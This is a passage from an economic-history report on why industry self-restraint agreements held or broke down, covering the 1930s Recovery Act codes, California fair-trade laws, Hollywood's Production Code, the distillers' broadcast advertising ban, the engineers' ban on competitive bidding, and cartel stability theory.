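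For example, the machine makers in the first section earned 16 instead of 10 by defecting, so G is 6. Suppose that code wages cost them another 2, and that losing the badge would cost 20. Leaving fines aside, a firm that sees an even chance of losing the badge expects defection to gain it 8 and lose it 10, so it complies. If it comes to think the chance is only 30 percent, the expected loss falls to 6 and it defects, even though the law, the badge and the wage rate haven't changed.

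Taylor and Klein argue that cheating spread in the spring of 1934 as firms learned that they had overestimated both the government's readiness to punish and the public's readiness to boycott. The compliance division, created in October 1933, had about 1,400 staff, or fewer than two for each code. Its local offices could investigate and persuade, but only Washington could take away a Blue Eagle, and only after a hearing and a chance to promise better behaviour. Fines and prison required a referral to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, and few owners went to prison. As firms saw others cheat without consequence, more of them did the same. Stronger enforcement came late and made little difference.

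Government enforcement had also weakened enforcement by the firms themselves. A cartel member can normally punish a price cut by cutting its own price, but under the codes this retaliation was also an offence. A compliant firm could also hope to gain customers from a rival that lost its badge. Firms therefore had reason to leave punishment to the government, and they had no obvious substitute when the government failed to punish violators.

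Taylor and Klein tested their account with data on many industries and found that output and wages varied with consumer confidence in the Blue Eagle. It is less certain which came first, because consumers might have lost faith in the badge after seeing firms that displayed it ignore their codes. Rising interest rates, which make firms less patient, can be ruled out as the cause because rates fell slightly, from 4.72 percent in July 1933 to 4.36 percent in April 1934.

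The codes stayed in force until the Supreme Court struck down the Act in May 1935, about a year after compliance had broken down. Like guild rules, they legally covered every firm in the trade, but Ford's refusal to sign showed that a large enough firm could hold out. Average pay rose up to June 1934, so the wage terms may have held better than the price terms, but an average cannot show how many employers were paying less than their code required.

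### Which codes held

In Taylor and Klein's model, a code is easier to sustain when an industry has few firms with similar costs. They cite Alexander (1994), who estimated how concentrated an industry had to be for its firms to sustain collusion before and after the Act.

Alexander (1997), as summarised by Genesove and Mullin, found that the macaroni industry had written its code to please its many small, inefficient producers. A few larger firms could make macaroni more cheaply and gained least from the code. When the government did not enforce it, these firms priced aggressively and the attempt at collusion failed.

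Vickers and Ziebarth (2014), in *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?*, used census records of individual plants and reached a more favourable verdict on the same industry. The gap between price and cost did not change after the Act, but prices became more alike across plants, changed less over time and responded less to changes in cost. Vickers and Ziebarth take these changes in pricing as signs that collusion increased.

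The two findings can be reconciled, because the code could have made pricing more uniform without making it more profitable, especially as firms also had to pay higher wages. Uniform prices are weaker evidence of collusion than wider margins would be, since requiring firms to file prices and give notice of changes could steady prices without collusion. Alexander's explanation is more useful for understanding the code's survival, because it identifies who defected and why. The lowest-cost producers had little interest in keeping a norm that the majority had adopted.

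Steel producers avoided this mistake. Their code gave U.S. Steel 511 votes and Bethlehem Steel 160, while the other thirty-eight firms had between 1 and 86 each. Genesove and Mullin cite evidence from Baker (1989) that the steel industry did gain from the collusion the Act made possible. They suggest that steel producers, like the sugar refiners, had learned from earlier cooperation. Under the refiners' 1933 draft, any change to the code needed the support of a majority of directors and of firms with two-thirds of the market. One success and one failure are too few to establish a rule about voting, and steel also had the advantage of being highly concentrated.

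### Retail fair trade, from Stockton to federal repeal

State law gave retailers more durable enforcement. "Fair trade" then meant that a manufacturer set a minimum retail price for its brand and shops agreed not to sell below it, though they could still compete on advice and delivery. The Supreme Court had banned such contracts in interstate trade in 1911, reasoning that they helped retailers fix prices together.

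The campaign that changed this began with Edna Gleason, a pharmacist who owned three drugstores in Stockton, California, a town of about 40,000 people. She worried most about the "pineboards", discount outlets that sold branded toiletries and medicines from cheap temporary premises. They employed no pharmacist and offered no delivery, so they could undercut even the chain stores. When one called Kut-Price came to Stockton in 1927, Gleason persuaded local merchants to open their own discount drugstore. By October she had bought out Kut-Price and liquidated its stock.

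That method could not work across a whole state. In 1929 Gleason and W. Bruce Philip, a lawyer and pharmacist, merged two regional druggists' associations, and the new association published price lists and asked members to report violators. At its 1930 convention Gleason accused a wholesaler of supplying cut-price shops, and it emerged that discount chains in southern California were buying in Chicago and New York from suppliers that did not insist on fair trade contracts. The druggists could not legally blacklist these shops, and the voluntary plan would not have stopped them even if every member had complied.

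So the druggists turned to the state legislature. Gleason and Philip surveyed more than 1,200 of them about prices, lost sales and the discounts that manufacturers gave to large chains, and Gleason visited every county to rally support. California passed its Fair Trade Act in the summer of 1931. At first the law bound only shops that had signed a contract. A 1933 amendment extended the minimum price to shops that had not signed and let anyone, including a competing druggist, sue a price-cutter. The amendment dealt with free riding much as a guild's legal monopoly had, but shops could still open where they liked.

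Manufacturers quickly began using California's law. The Miles Medical Company set up a subsidiary in the state and sent more than 4,000 contracts to wholesalers and retailers. It also sued two discounters, Sontag and Thrifty, which settled out of court. In 1936 the California Supreme Court upheld the law against a Beverly Hills retailer who had sold Max Factor cosmetics below the set price. Nearly every state passed a similar statute during the 1930s, and some copied a typing error from California's. In 1937 Congress passed the Miller-Tydings Act, which allowed the contracts in trade between states that had such laws.

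Fair trade survived the ruling that struck down the Recovery Act codes, partly because it rested on state rather than federal power and partly because the businesses with the most to gain from it could enforce it themselves. A druggist losing customers to a discounter could sue without waiting for a federal official, and a manufacturer could enforce its own contracts.

The weakness of the fair trade laws was that they protected only manufacturers' brands, so a department store could sell its own brand at any price. Macy's advertised its brands as the cheaper alternative and lobbied against the laws. After the Second World War, discount retailing spread, and customers had less reason to pay for a pharmacist's advice on toothpaste they already knew. This made defecting more profitable, because a shop with lower costs could attract far more customers by cutting prices than a traditional druggist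 could. It also moved sales towards shops and products the norm did not cover.

Inflation removed the original justification for the laws. In the early 1930s supporters could present a minimum price as a defence against a spiral of price cuts, closures and unemployment. Once prices were rising anyway, the same minimum seemed to make shopping even more expensive. Economists at the University of Chicago attacked fair trade as a burden on consumers, and consumers increasingly shopped elsewhere. Congress ended the federal exemption in 1975. By then the formal rule had lasted forty-four years, counting from California's law, but compliance and coverage had been eroding for much of the postwar period. Historians trace that erosion through trade journals, lawsuits and advertising, which show its direction better than its speed.

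### Whether the Depression made or broke these norms

The Sugar Institute was formed nearly two years before the 1929 stock market crash, in an industry that already had excess capacity. The Depression hurt sugar much less than most industries. American industrial production fell 24 percent between December 1929 and December 1930, while sugar consumption fell only 3.6 percent in 1930. It fell another 2 percent in 1931 and 5 percent in 1932. Two small refiners failed, but the Institute continued to operate.

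Genesove and Mullin think the slump, if anything, gave refiners more reason to cooperate, because price competition in a glutted market would have been even less profitable than usual. In the machine makers' example, lower profits after a breakdown also encouraged cooperation by reducing the discount factor the makers needed to keep testing. In Taylor and Klein's model, however, falling demand makes defection more attractive. The sugar case cannot show which view is right, because demand for sugar hardly fell.

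The Recovery Act codes were more clearly a product of the Depression, which led Congress to suspend antitrust law and business leaders to accept higher wages in exchange. But a further fall in demand probably doesn't explain why the codes broke down, because prices rose about 7 percent between July 1933 and the crisis of April 1934. By then, firms had learned to expect little enforcement.

Falling prices during the Depression strained the California druggists' voluntary price lists of 1929 and 1930. Their association could not relieve the strain because the cheapest sellers had never agreed to the lists. The falling prices then helped the druggists win a law that bound those sellers too.

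## Film, liquor and engineering codes, 1930 to 1996

Unlike California's druggists, who asked their legislature for a law to bind their competitors, Hollywood's film studios wanted to keep legislatures out of their business. In 1921 legislators in 37 states introduced almost a hundred bills to censor films. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that free speech protections did not cover films, so the studios could not expect the courts to stop a censor. They might have had to cut a different version of each film for every state.

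In 1922 the studios hired Will Hays, a former postmaster general, to run their trade association. In 1927 the association listed eleven subjects for members to avoid and twenty-six to treat carefully, but it had no way to enforce the list. Martin Quigley, a trade paper editor, and Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, wrote a fuller set of rules, the Motion Picture Production Code, which the members adopted in March 1930. Films had to show crime as wrong and could not make adultery attractive. The code also banned depictions of drug trafficking, homosexuality and romance between black and white characters.

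The Code was a restraint norm because scandal sold tickets, and a studio that left it out gave up sales. The benefit to the public is much less clear. The Code's administrators later used a rule about respecting other countries to stop Warner Bros. from making a film about Nazi concentration camps.

### A code without a penalty, 1930 to 1934

Jason Joy, who applied the Code for Hays, reviewed about 500 films a year with a small staff. He could not order cuts, so he reasoned with producers and sometimes pleaded. If a producer appealed, the studios made the final decision, and they had good reason to be lenient because their own films would face the same review.

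The Depression made restraint expensive for the studios. By rough trade estimates, Americans bought about 90 million cinema tickets a week in 1930 and about 60 million in 1932 and 1933. Violent and risqué films still drew crowds, so studios short of money kept making them. As early as 1931, a screenwriter told the *Hollywood Reporter* that the Code was no longer even a joke, "just a memory". Paramount and RKO both went into receivership in 1933. A company that may not survive the year has little reason to protect the industry's future reputation, which in the repeated game means it has a low discount factor.

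### The seal and the cinemas

In 1934 the Archbishop of Cincinnati, John McNicholas, founded the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from films that offended Christian morality. The United States had about twenty million Catholics, and other churches supported the campaign. The studios had lost about a third of their audience and could not withstand losing much more. Falling demand had given each studio a reason to break the Code, but it also made them more vulnerable to a boycott.

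On 13 June 1934 the association created the Production Code Administration, under the prominent Catholic layman Joseph Breen. Every film that members released from 1 July onwards needed the administration's seal of approval, and a member that ignored the rule faced a $25,000 fine. The fine alone would hardly have stopped a studio with a likely hit, since a feature film could easily cost ten times as much to make.

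The studios' control of cinemas was a stronger sanction. In 1945 the five largest studios had an interest in only about 17 percent of American cinemas, but these included at least 70 percent of the first-run cinemas in cities of more than 100,000 people. Producers could not expect to show a film there without a seal. The Code therefore constrained independent producers who had never agreed to it, whereas the Sugar Institute had no comparable power over beet producers.

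Breen's office also reviewed scripts, so it could find a breach while it was still cheap to fix and before the film had earned anything. Breen objected to any explicit statement in *Casablanca* that the two lovers had slept together in Paris. Alfred Hitchcock had to change the plot of *Rebecca* so that the husband no longer murdered his first wife.

Some marginal producers evaded the Code by selling lurid films, often disguised as morality tales, to cinemas outside the studio chains. The main studios followed the Code closely enough to withdraw several older films from circulation and remake some of them, including *The Maltese Falcon*.

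### How the Code came apart, 1946 to 1968

Antitrust law removed the film code's strongest sanction, the studios' control of cinemas. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against Paramount and the other large studios, which then had to sell their cinemas. Independent cinema owners had less to gain from protecting Hollywood's reputation and could book any film that sold tickets, including European films that nobody had submitted to Breen.

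Weekly cinema attendance fell from about 90 million in 1946 to about 40 million in 1960, by similarly rough estimates. Television offered free entertainment at home under a code even stricter than the film industry's, so it competed directly with family films but could not show more daring ones. Restraint therefore cost studios more revenue than it had before.

Members had accepted the Code largely to avoid government censorship, and that threat also receded. New York had revoked the licence of *The Miracle*, an Italian short film that the state's censors considered a mockery of the Nativity. The distributor sued, and in 1952 the Supreme Court overturned its 1915 decision and extended free speech protection to films.

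Howard Hughes's western *The Outlaw* made money without the association's seal on its general release in 1946, when the studios still owned cinemas. In 1953 United Artists became the first member of the association to distribute a film without one. The film, Otto Preminger's *The Moon Is Blue*, was a comedy about a young woman who tells two suitors that she means to stay a virgin until marriage, and it was also a success. In 1955 Preminger made *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about drug addiction. The association refused it a seal, and United Artists resigned.

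Columbia defected from the code without resigning from the association. Its agreement barred it from distributing a film without a seal but did not mention subsidiaries. In 1956 Columbia bought a company that imported foreign films and used it to distribute *And God Created Woman*. United Artists bought a similar company in 1958, and within a decade all the major studios were distributing foreign art films.

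The association tightened the Code in 1951, then relaxed it in 1956 to permit stories about adultery, prostitution and interracial romance. In 1965 it voted six to three to approve *The Pawnbroker*, a film about a Holocaust survivor that included bare breasts, and called the approval a special case. The next year Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer released *Blowup* without a seal, under a company name it had invented for the purpose. Jack Valenti, who took over the association in 1966, disliked the Code, and on 1 November 1968 he replaced it with age ratings.

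The sale of the cinemas, the free speech ruling, television and more tolerant audiences all came within about ten years, so their effects are hard to separate. The success of *The Outlaw* suggests that audiences were changing before the studios sold their cinemas. But the biggest studios did not openly defy the Code until much later, which fits the view that they needed cinemas to show films that broke it as well as audiences who wanted to see them. The Code's text lasted thirty-eight years, and the studios complied closely for perhaps twenty.

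### The spirits advertising ban

American distillers had a simpler norm, which kept their advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. Anyone with a radio or television could notice a breach, so the ban needed no inspectors.

There is no documented history of why distillers adopted their ban on broadcast advertising. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* (1996), a spokeswoman for their trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States, said that distillers were glad to have their licences back soon after Prohibition and offered to stay off radio as a peace gesture. They later extended the ban to television, which they treated as "radio with pictures". Federal law never required the ban, and brewers and winemakers, who faced less hostility, made no such promise.

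The ban probably cost distillers little while sales were strong, before they began to fall. It may even have saved money, because no distiller had to buy airtime to match a rival.

Reports of the decline in liquor consumption vary. The Minnesota Daily, a student newspaper, reported in November 1996 that Americans' consumption of hard liquor had dropped 27.7 percent in fifteen years. The policy magazine Regulation (1998) counted from 1979, the industry's best year, and reported a 32 percent fall, from about 200 million nine-litre cases to 135 million in 1996. The starting year probably explains most of the difference. A 27.7 percent drop to 135 million cases implies about 187 million fifteen years earlier, which is plausible two years after a peak of 200 million. A claim of a 40 percent decline would fit the same sales if it referred to consumption per person, because the population grew by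 nearly a fifth between 1979 and 1996.

Between 1970 and 1995, distillers' share of the alcohol market fell from 44 to 29 percent, while beer's rose from 45 to 59 percent. Distillers blamed beer advertising for part of their decline. The council's board represented companies that sold about 90 percent of American spirits but only about 26 percent of all alcohol. The companies that sold the rest could advertise freely.

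The ban probably did not cause much of the decline in spirits sales. Sales of beer and wine rose only 5 percent after 1979, so most of the lost spirits sales did not go to them. Whiskey accounted for most of the fall, while vodka, rum and tequila gained share under the same ban. Analysts also pointed to healthier habits, drink-driving laws and a growing taste for weaker drinks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, had reviewed the research and found no reliable evidence that alcohol advertising significantly affected total consumption. If advertising mostly moves drinkers between brands, the ban hurt distillers only to the extent that it moved drinkers from spirits to beer and wine. Many distillers thought the ban did hurt them, and firms decide whether to keep a norm based on what they believe it costs them.

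### Seagram breaks the ban

In the autumn of 1995 executives at Seagram, one of the largest distillers, wrote a 27-page memorandum on broadcast advertising. They had evidence that television had built sales of other products, including cameras and nicotine patches, and they wanted to reach drinkers under thirty. They also foresaw that stations might refuse the ads for fear of regulators. According to the magazine Regulation, they chose to begin on cable and local channels without an announcement.

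Before Seagram advertised liquor on television, another company had advertised Presidente brandy on Spanish-language channels for five years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Hard-Liquor Firms Urged to Stay on Wagon* (1996) reported, and few people had objected. Seagram's first commercial, for Crown Royal whisky, ran in March 1996 during cable coverage of a little-watched equestrian event. In June the company ran it on KRIS-TV in Corpus Christi, Texas, whose owner said he wanted to open television to liquor.

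This time the White House urged distillers to keep their voluntary ban on broadcast advertising, and President Clinton repeated the appeal in a radio address. Representative Joseph Kennedy proposed making the ban law, but his bill stalled. A federal ban on truthful liquor commercials would also have been hard to defend after May 1996, when the Supreme Court struck down Rhode Island's restrictions on advertising liquor prices.

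Seagram's rivals did not punish it either. The companies behind Jack Daniel's whiskey and Smirnoff vodka told the Los Angeles Times that they were inclined to end the ban (*Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*, 1996). United Distillers, which owned Johnnie Walker, had no plans to advertise but supported Seagram's right to do so. When Seagram expanded its campaign that autumn, the maker of Baileys also began looking for airtime. On 7 November 1996 the council's board voted unanimously to repeal the ban.

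The two machine makers keep testing because each knows that if it stops, the other will too. The same threat could not deter Seagram from breaking the liquor industry's ban on broadcast advertising, because the other distillers would have been happy to drop the ban too. Seagram's breach in effect started a renegotiation, and the industry dropped the ban only eight months later.

### Liquor stays off the networks

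Federal regulators objected to the repeal but did little. Reed Hundt, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, urged television executives to reject liquor ads. In July 1997, with one seat vacant, the commission split two to two on whether to open an inquiry, so it did not open one. The FTC did investigate alcohol advertising, but its head of consumer protection thought it would be hard to justify treating liquor differently from beer and wine.

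The television networks were a bigger obstacle. ABC, CBS and Fox refused to carry liquor ads, and NBC advised its local stations against them. Brewers had spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995, and broadcasters feared that a public backlash over liquor would cost them the beer ads as well. The chairman of Black Entertainment Television, which did accept liquor ads, suspected that the networks did not want to anger Hundt while the FCC was deciding whether to charge broadcasters for new digital channels. Under either explanation, the networks cared little about upholding the distillers' old promise.

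Seagram therefore relied mainly on independent stations in smaller markets. By April 1998 its ads had run in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram to Continue TV-Radio Advertising*.

NBC changed its policy in December 2001, when it made a deal with Diageo, a British drinks company, and ran a Smirnoff ad during *Saturday Night Live*. The ads were to carry only warnings about alcohol abuse for the first four months, and one in five would carry a warning after that. The House and Senate commerce committees asked NBC to reconsider or explain itself at hearings. The network gave up the plan on 20 March 2002 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials*, 2002). More than five years after the distillers dropped their norm, other companies were still enforcing much of it on network television.

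### The engineers' ban on competitive bidding

The distillers believed their norm reduced their sales, whereas the norm of the National Society of Professional Engineers probably raised its members' incomes. The Society had about 69,000 members in the 1970s, including some 12,000 consultants who designed bridges, factories and other structures for clients.

In 1964, the National Society of Professional Engineers adopted a rule that barred an engineer from giving a prospective client any price information that would let the client compare engineers. The client had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before the two could negotiate a fee. If they failed to agree, the client could start again with another engineer. If the client insisted on competing bids, the engineer had to withdraw. The Society did not set the fees itself.

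The federal government sued in 1972. The Society replied that the rule protected the public. It argued that careful design takes time, and that it is cheaper for an engineer to specify an inefficient structure than to work out a better one. An engineer who had won a job with a very low bid would therefore be tempted to cut corners, and people might die.

The argument made some economic sense. Engineering fees came to about 5 percent of construction costs, but engineers' work directly determined 50 to 80 percent of those costs. Cutting the fee by a tenth would save the client only 0.5 percent of construction costs, and a less careful design could easily add more than that. The people who later drove over a bridge also had no say in choosing its engineer.

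In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether it was true. The trial court had not determined whether competition had ever led to unsafe engineering, and the justices held that it did not have to.

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids "every" contract that restrains trade. Since all contracts restrain someone, courts apply a "rule of reason" and strike down only unreasonable restraints. A defendant cannot win by offering just any sensible reason, because the court asks whether the agreement promotes competition or suppresses it. Some agreements, such as price fixing, suppress it so plainly that judges don't need to study the industry. For others, they look at the market, the history of the restraint and the reasons for it.

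The engineers' rule failed this test because it stopped every client from comparing prices, however simple the job and however well the client understood engineering. The safety defence made the Society's position worse, because if low bids were dangerous, the rule could protect the public only by keeping prices higher, which the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. The justices called the safety argument a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Act.

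They added that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, believing that it improves safety and quality as well as price. An industry that thinks it should be an exception can ask Congress for an exemption, as insurers and farm cooperatives had done successfully. Courts could not grant one on grounds of safety, because the makers of cars, drugs and aircraft parts, which can all kill people, would have the same claim.

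The Society also pointed to the Brooks Act, under which federal agencies selected engineers in much the way the Society recommended. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that a single buyer may decide not to shop on price, but sellers may not jointly impose that decision on all buyers.

Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed with the result but saw no need to decide whether benefits other than competition could ever justify a profession's rule. He thought this rule was far too broad in any case, because under it a client could not consult several engineers at once even after giving each a full description of the job.

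The National Society of Professional Engineers could no longer issue any opinion or guideline implying that competitive bidding was unethical, but it could ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Individual engineers could still decline to bid, as Quinn (1980) told his fellow engineers in *The United States Supreme Court Decision in the Case of the National Society of Professional Engineers*. Similar restraints persisted in other trades. The Department of Justice sued nine Hawaiian construction associations on a single day in 1987 over rules that restricted bidding, according to its *Competitive Impact Statement* in a case against masonry contractors in the state.

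### Which safety standards rivals may still set

The ruling left room for most ordinary safety standards. The justices noted with apparent approval that courts had upheld restrictions on how firms market a product when the restrictions had no anticompetitive effect and reasonably served the seller's main purpose of protecting the public from harm or itself from liability. Ethical rules that help a market work, such as a rule against deceiving clients, could also be lawful.

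Officials who enforced the law in the following decades interpreted it leniently. In *Business Self-Regulation*, Rule (1989), then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that binding minimum standards were crucial where buyers cannot judge quality and a mistake could cause a disaster, such as a commuter airliner crash. But he warned that firms could use a safety code as cover for a cartel, and that a meeting about standards gives rivals a chance to discuss prices. If a code significantly harmed competition, its members would have to show that its benefits outweighed the harm.

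Pitofsky (1998), who chaired the FTC, said in *Self Regulation and Antitrust* that an association runs virtually no antitrust risk if it announces guidelines that its members do not agree to follow. It can also tell the public which members fall short, provided that its procedures are fair. He accepted that purely voluntary schemes may not work and thought that associations could sometimes penalise offenders, though courts look harder at penalties than at advice. He suspected that the engineers had lost partly because the justices did not believe that competitive bidding would make buildings fall down, and that the justices might have written a different opinion if they had. His guess is reasonable, but an association would be unwise to rely on it, because the opinion makes the truth of the safety claim irrelevant.

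Valentine, who was the FTC's general counsel, drew three questions from a later case about dentists in Indiana. Their federation had forbidden members to give patients' X-rays to insurance companies, supposedly to protect the quality of care. The questions are whether the members share the same economic interest, whether the rule is mandatory, and whether the group has market power. All three answers counted against the dentists. They were in the same business, the rule was compulsory, and although they were a small minority of the state's dentists, they dominated the market in three communities.

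A voluntary standard can still break the law, as the makers of steel electrical conduit found. Conduit is the tubing that carries wires through a building, and a new competitor had begun to make it from plastic. When the private association that wrote the national electrical code met to vote on approving plastic conduit, steel interests sent 230 new members solely to vote against it, and it lost by 394 votes to 390. The association could not force anyone to follow the code, but many states and cities had written it into law, so the vote shut the competitor out of much of the market. The Supreme Court allowed the plastic manufacturer's antitrust claim in 1988.

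On this reading of the law, the two machine makers could probably agree on a safety test if it measured real hazards and a newcomer could pass it on the same terms. An agreement to limit how many machines they sold would be harder to defend, and an agreement not to undercut each other, on the grounds that cheap machines are dangerous, would be harder still. The same distinctions apply to AI developers and other rivals who want to coordinate on safety.

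The law also affects how well such a norm can last. A published guideline that no firm has promised to follow carries the least legal risk, but a firm loses little by ignoring it. Heavier punishments deter better but carry more legal risk. The film studios enforced the Production Code very effectively through their control of cinemas, but they lost that control in an antitrust case about their power over cinemas, not about censorship.

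### What the norms cost, and who could enforce them

| Norm | Cost to members shortly before it ended | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Production Code, 1930–1968 | High, because television already supplied family entertainment and foreign films attracted adults | Church boycotts and state censors, both much weaker by the 1960s; independent cinemas had little reason to help |
| Spirits advertising ban, 1936–1996 | Uncertain, though most distillers thought it substantial | Broadcasters, under pressure from federal officials |
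| Ban on competitive bidding, 1964–1978 | Probably none, since it kept fees up | Government agencies, for their own contracts only |

The cost of self-restraint is hardest to judge for the distillers, because they could measure the sales they had lost but not what they had saved on airtime. They spent $87.8 million on advertising in the first half of 1996, and would have had to nearly double their budget to match even a quarter of what brewers spent on television.

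The film studios' actions are better evidence of what the Code cost them than any estimate. Columbia bought a company to get around the Code, and United Artists gave up its membership. No engineer had a similar reason to leave the Society. A consultant who wanted to win work on price would have preferred to bid, but most members benefited from a rule that spared them all from bidding. Members enforced the rule by contacting colleagues and prospective clients who departed from it, and it showed little sign of collapse before a lawsuit ended it.

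Some of the restraint continued after the rules ended. Federal agencies still chose engineers on qualifications before price because the Brooks Act required it. The television networks still turned away liquor ads to protect their income from beer ads. Once the studios had sold their cinemas, cinema operators had no comparable reason to insist on Breen's seal.

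## Economists explain and measure why agreements break, 1964 to 2016

The major film studios eventually defied the Production Code openly, and Seagram advertised its whisky on television. Economists have worried more about secret breaches. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, George Stigler (1964) argued that secret cheating was the main threat to a cartel, a group of firms that agree to fix prices or divide up a market. Each member can gain by secretly selling below the agreed price. Rivals who lose sales eventually cut their own prices, and the agreement collapses. The firms may try again later and fail again.

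Stigler thought the temptation to cheat was greatest when customers were large, because a single secret discount could win a big share of the market. Many economists concluded that cartels were bound to fail. Friedman weakened that conclusion by using repeated games to show that patient firms can deter cheating if they can detect it. Later economists asked what happens when firms cannot clearly observe one another's actions, or when demand changes.

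### What changing demand does to a norm

The two machine makers from the first section each earn 10 a period while both test, 16 for one period by defecting alone, and 4 in every period after that. Suppose their discount factor is 0.55, slightly above the 0.5 they need. Defecting gains a firm 6 now and costs it 6 in every later period. In today's terms, that future loss is

6 × (0.55 + 0.55² + …) = 6 × 0.55/0.45 ≈ 7.3.

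The loss exceeds the gain, so both keep testing.

Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, agreed with Stigler that secret cheating was the main threat but explained price wars differently. Firms in their model see only the market price, not what their rivals produce, and the price can fall either because a rival cheats or because demand drops. When the price falls very low, the firms compete freely for a while and then cooperate again. Nobody cheats, because cheating would probably start a price war. But a drop in demand can start one too, and the firms have to go through with it, because they would be tempted to cheat if the cartel excused every low price.

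The machine makers would face the same problem if neither could observe the other's tests. Suppose a skipped test always gives the rival a period of poor sales, but sales are also poor in 5 percent of periods for unrelated reasons. Both firms respond to poor sales by dropping the test for a fixed number of periods. With the same average profits and discount factor, four periods are just too few to deter defection, but five are enough. The firms then go without testing about a fifth of the time, even though neither has defected. If false alarms occur in 10 percent of periods, even dropping the test permanently would not deter defection.

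Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, assumed that firms can see demand perfectly. In their model, firms are most tempted to cheat during a boom, because they can take more sales from rivals today while future profits are no higher than usual. If a boom multiplies this period's profits by 1.5, the machine makers' gain from defecting rises from 6 to 9. That exceeds the future loss, which is still 7.3, so the norm breaks.

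That result depends on the boom being temporary. In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, John Haltiwanger and Joseph Harrington (1991) model demand as cyclical, so firms can partly foresee it. Cooperation is then hardest when demand is falling, because firms have less future profit to protect. If the machine makers expect all profits to shrink by 20 percent a period from now on, the future loss from defecting becomes 6 × 0.44/0.56, or about 4.7. The gain from defecting today is still 6, so the norm breaks again.

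| Demand for machines | Gain from defecting now | Future loss | Norm holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6 | 7.3 | Yes |
| Half as high again, this period only | 9 | 7.3 | No |
| Half as high again, permanently | 9 | 11 | Yes |
| Growing 10% a period | 6 | 9.2 | Yes |
| Shrinking 20% a period | 6 | 4.7 | No |

These norms break easily because the firms are barely patient enough to keep them. At a discount factor of 0.9, the future loss under the same 20 percent decline would be 15.4, and neither the boom nor the decline would tempt any firm to break the norm.

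The machine makers could also keep a weaker form of the norm by agreeing on a shorter test during a boom, provided that skipping it gained a firm no more than 7.3. Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel similarly survives a boom by lowering its price until cheating is no longer profitable.

### The railway cartel of the 1880s

In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) applied the theory to the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railways that carried freight between the Midwest and the east coast before the United States had a federal antitrust law. He used weekly data on rates and grain shipments to distinguish periods of cooperation from price wars. In their survey of cartel research, *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) consider it fairly conclusive that the railways switched between cooperation and price wars.

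Such switching fits both Stigler's theory and Green and Porter's. Green and Porter would treat a price war as enforcement within one long agreement, while Stigler would treat it as the end of one agreement before another begins. Paul MacAvoy argued in 1965 that the railway cartels failed because members could not stop one another from cheating, but Thomas Ulen disputed this in 1979.

Levenstein and Suslow lean towards MacAvoy's view. They count three periods of cooperation, lasting 1.7 years on average, which makes this the least stable cartel among the nineteen industries they compared. Southern railways cooperated for about three times as long, possibly because their lines competed less directly. Customers also learned to exploit the price wars, with grain brokers storing their goods in Chicago until the next one began. The price wars were at best a weak way to hold the agreement together.

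Cartels with better information seldom relied on price wars. The Sugar Institute's members mostly ignored or matched one another's breaches. According to a study by Jonathan Baker, unexpected falls in demand in the 1930s steel industry led only to short, mild bouts of competition.

### More members and new rivals

The demand models keep the number of firms fixed. In the standard model of price competition, N identical firms share a total profit Π in each period. Any one of them can take nearly all of it for one period by undercutting the others slightly, after which competition reduces everyone's profit to zero. Cooperating is worth Π/N in every period, or Π/[N(1 − δ)] in total, and defecting is worth Π. Firms therefore cooperate only if

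δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Two firms can therefore cooperate at interest rates of up to 100 percent a period, five at up to 25 percent and ten at up to about 11 percent. A newcomer makes the agreement harder to sustain even if it joins, because each member's share shrinks while the profit from defecting stays the same. The formula probably overstates this effect, since few firms have the capacity to serve a whole market at short notice.

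The evidence on the number of members does not fit the formula well. In Richard Posner's 1970 study of American price-fixing cases, 52 percent of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 percent of larger ones. Trade associations may explain part of this, because they can collect figures and settle disputes for a large group. Very small groups may also keep prices high without any explicit agreement, in which case they would not appear in the records.

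Firms that stay outside an agreement are a more obvious danger. A group of vitamin B6 producers fixed prices in the early 1990s, while Chinese firms outside the group increased their share of the world market from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993. By mid-1994 the members had decided that their agreement was no longer workable. In this report's terms, coverage had collapsed, although the members were still willing to cooperate.

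Some cartels fought back against outside competitors. British shipping lines often met a new competitor with a price war on its routes, which typically lasted three months and cut rates by half. The producers of organic peroxides, which are industrial chemicals, agreed on which competitor each of them would buy. American salt producers in the nineteenth century tried many ways of fixing prices, but new producers could enter the market so easily that every arrangement collapsed within a year or two.

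### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow compared studies of many cartels with histories of single industries. Average cartel life in the multi-cartel studies ranged from 3.7 to 10 years and was typically about five, but the distribution had two peaks. In their own sample of 42 international cartels from the 1990s, many lasted only one year, about twice as many lasted between four and six, and a few lasted for decades.

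The industry histories gave a much higher average of 14 years but a median of only six. A few very long-lived cartels account for the difference, including the De Beers diamond cartel, which lasted a century before it first broke down. Historians also tend to choose industries with a long record of collusion.

Even five years is fairly long by business standards, since about 62 percent of new American firms leave their market within that time. But cartel duration figures usually measure how long an agreement formally existed, and some cartels continued on paper with little effect on prices.

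Average life also depends on how researchers treat interruptions. If a cartel breaks down and forms again the next year, one researcher may count two short agreements and another a single long one. Among copper producers, but not sugar producers, each new agreement generally lasted longer than the one before, which suggests that the copper producers were learning. Swedish brewers spent a decade in largely unsuccessful negotiations before forming a cartel in 1894, and in 1906 they formed another that lasted fifty years.

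### Why they ended

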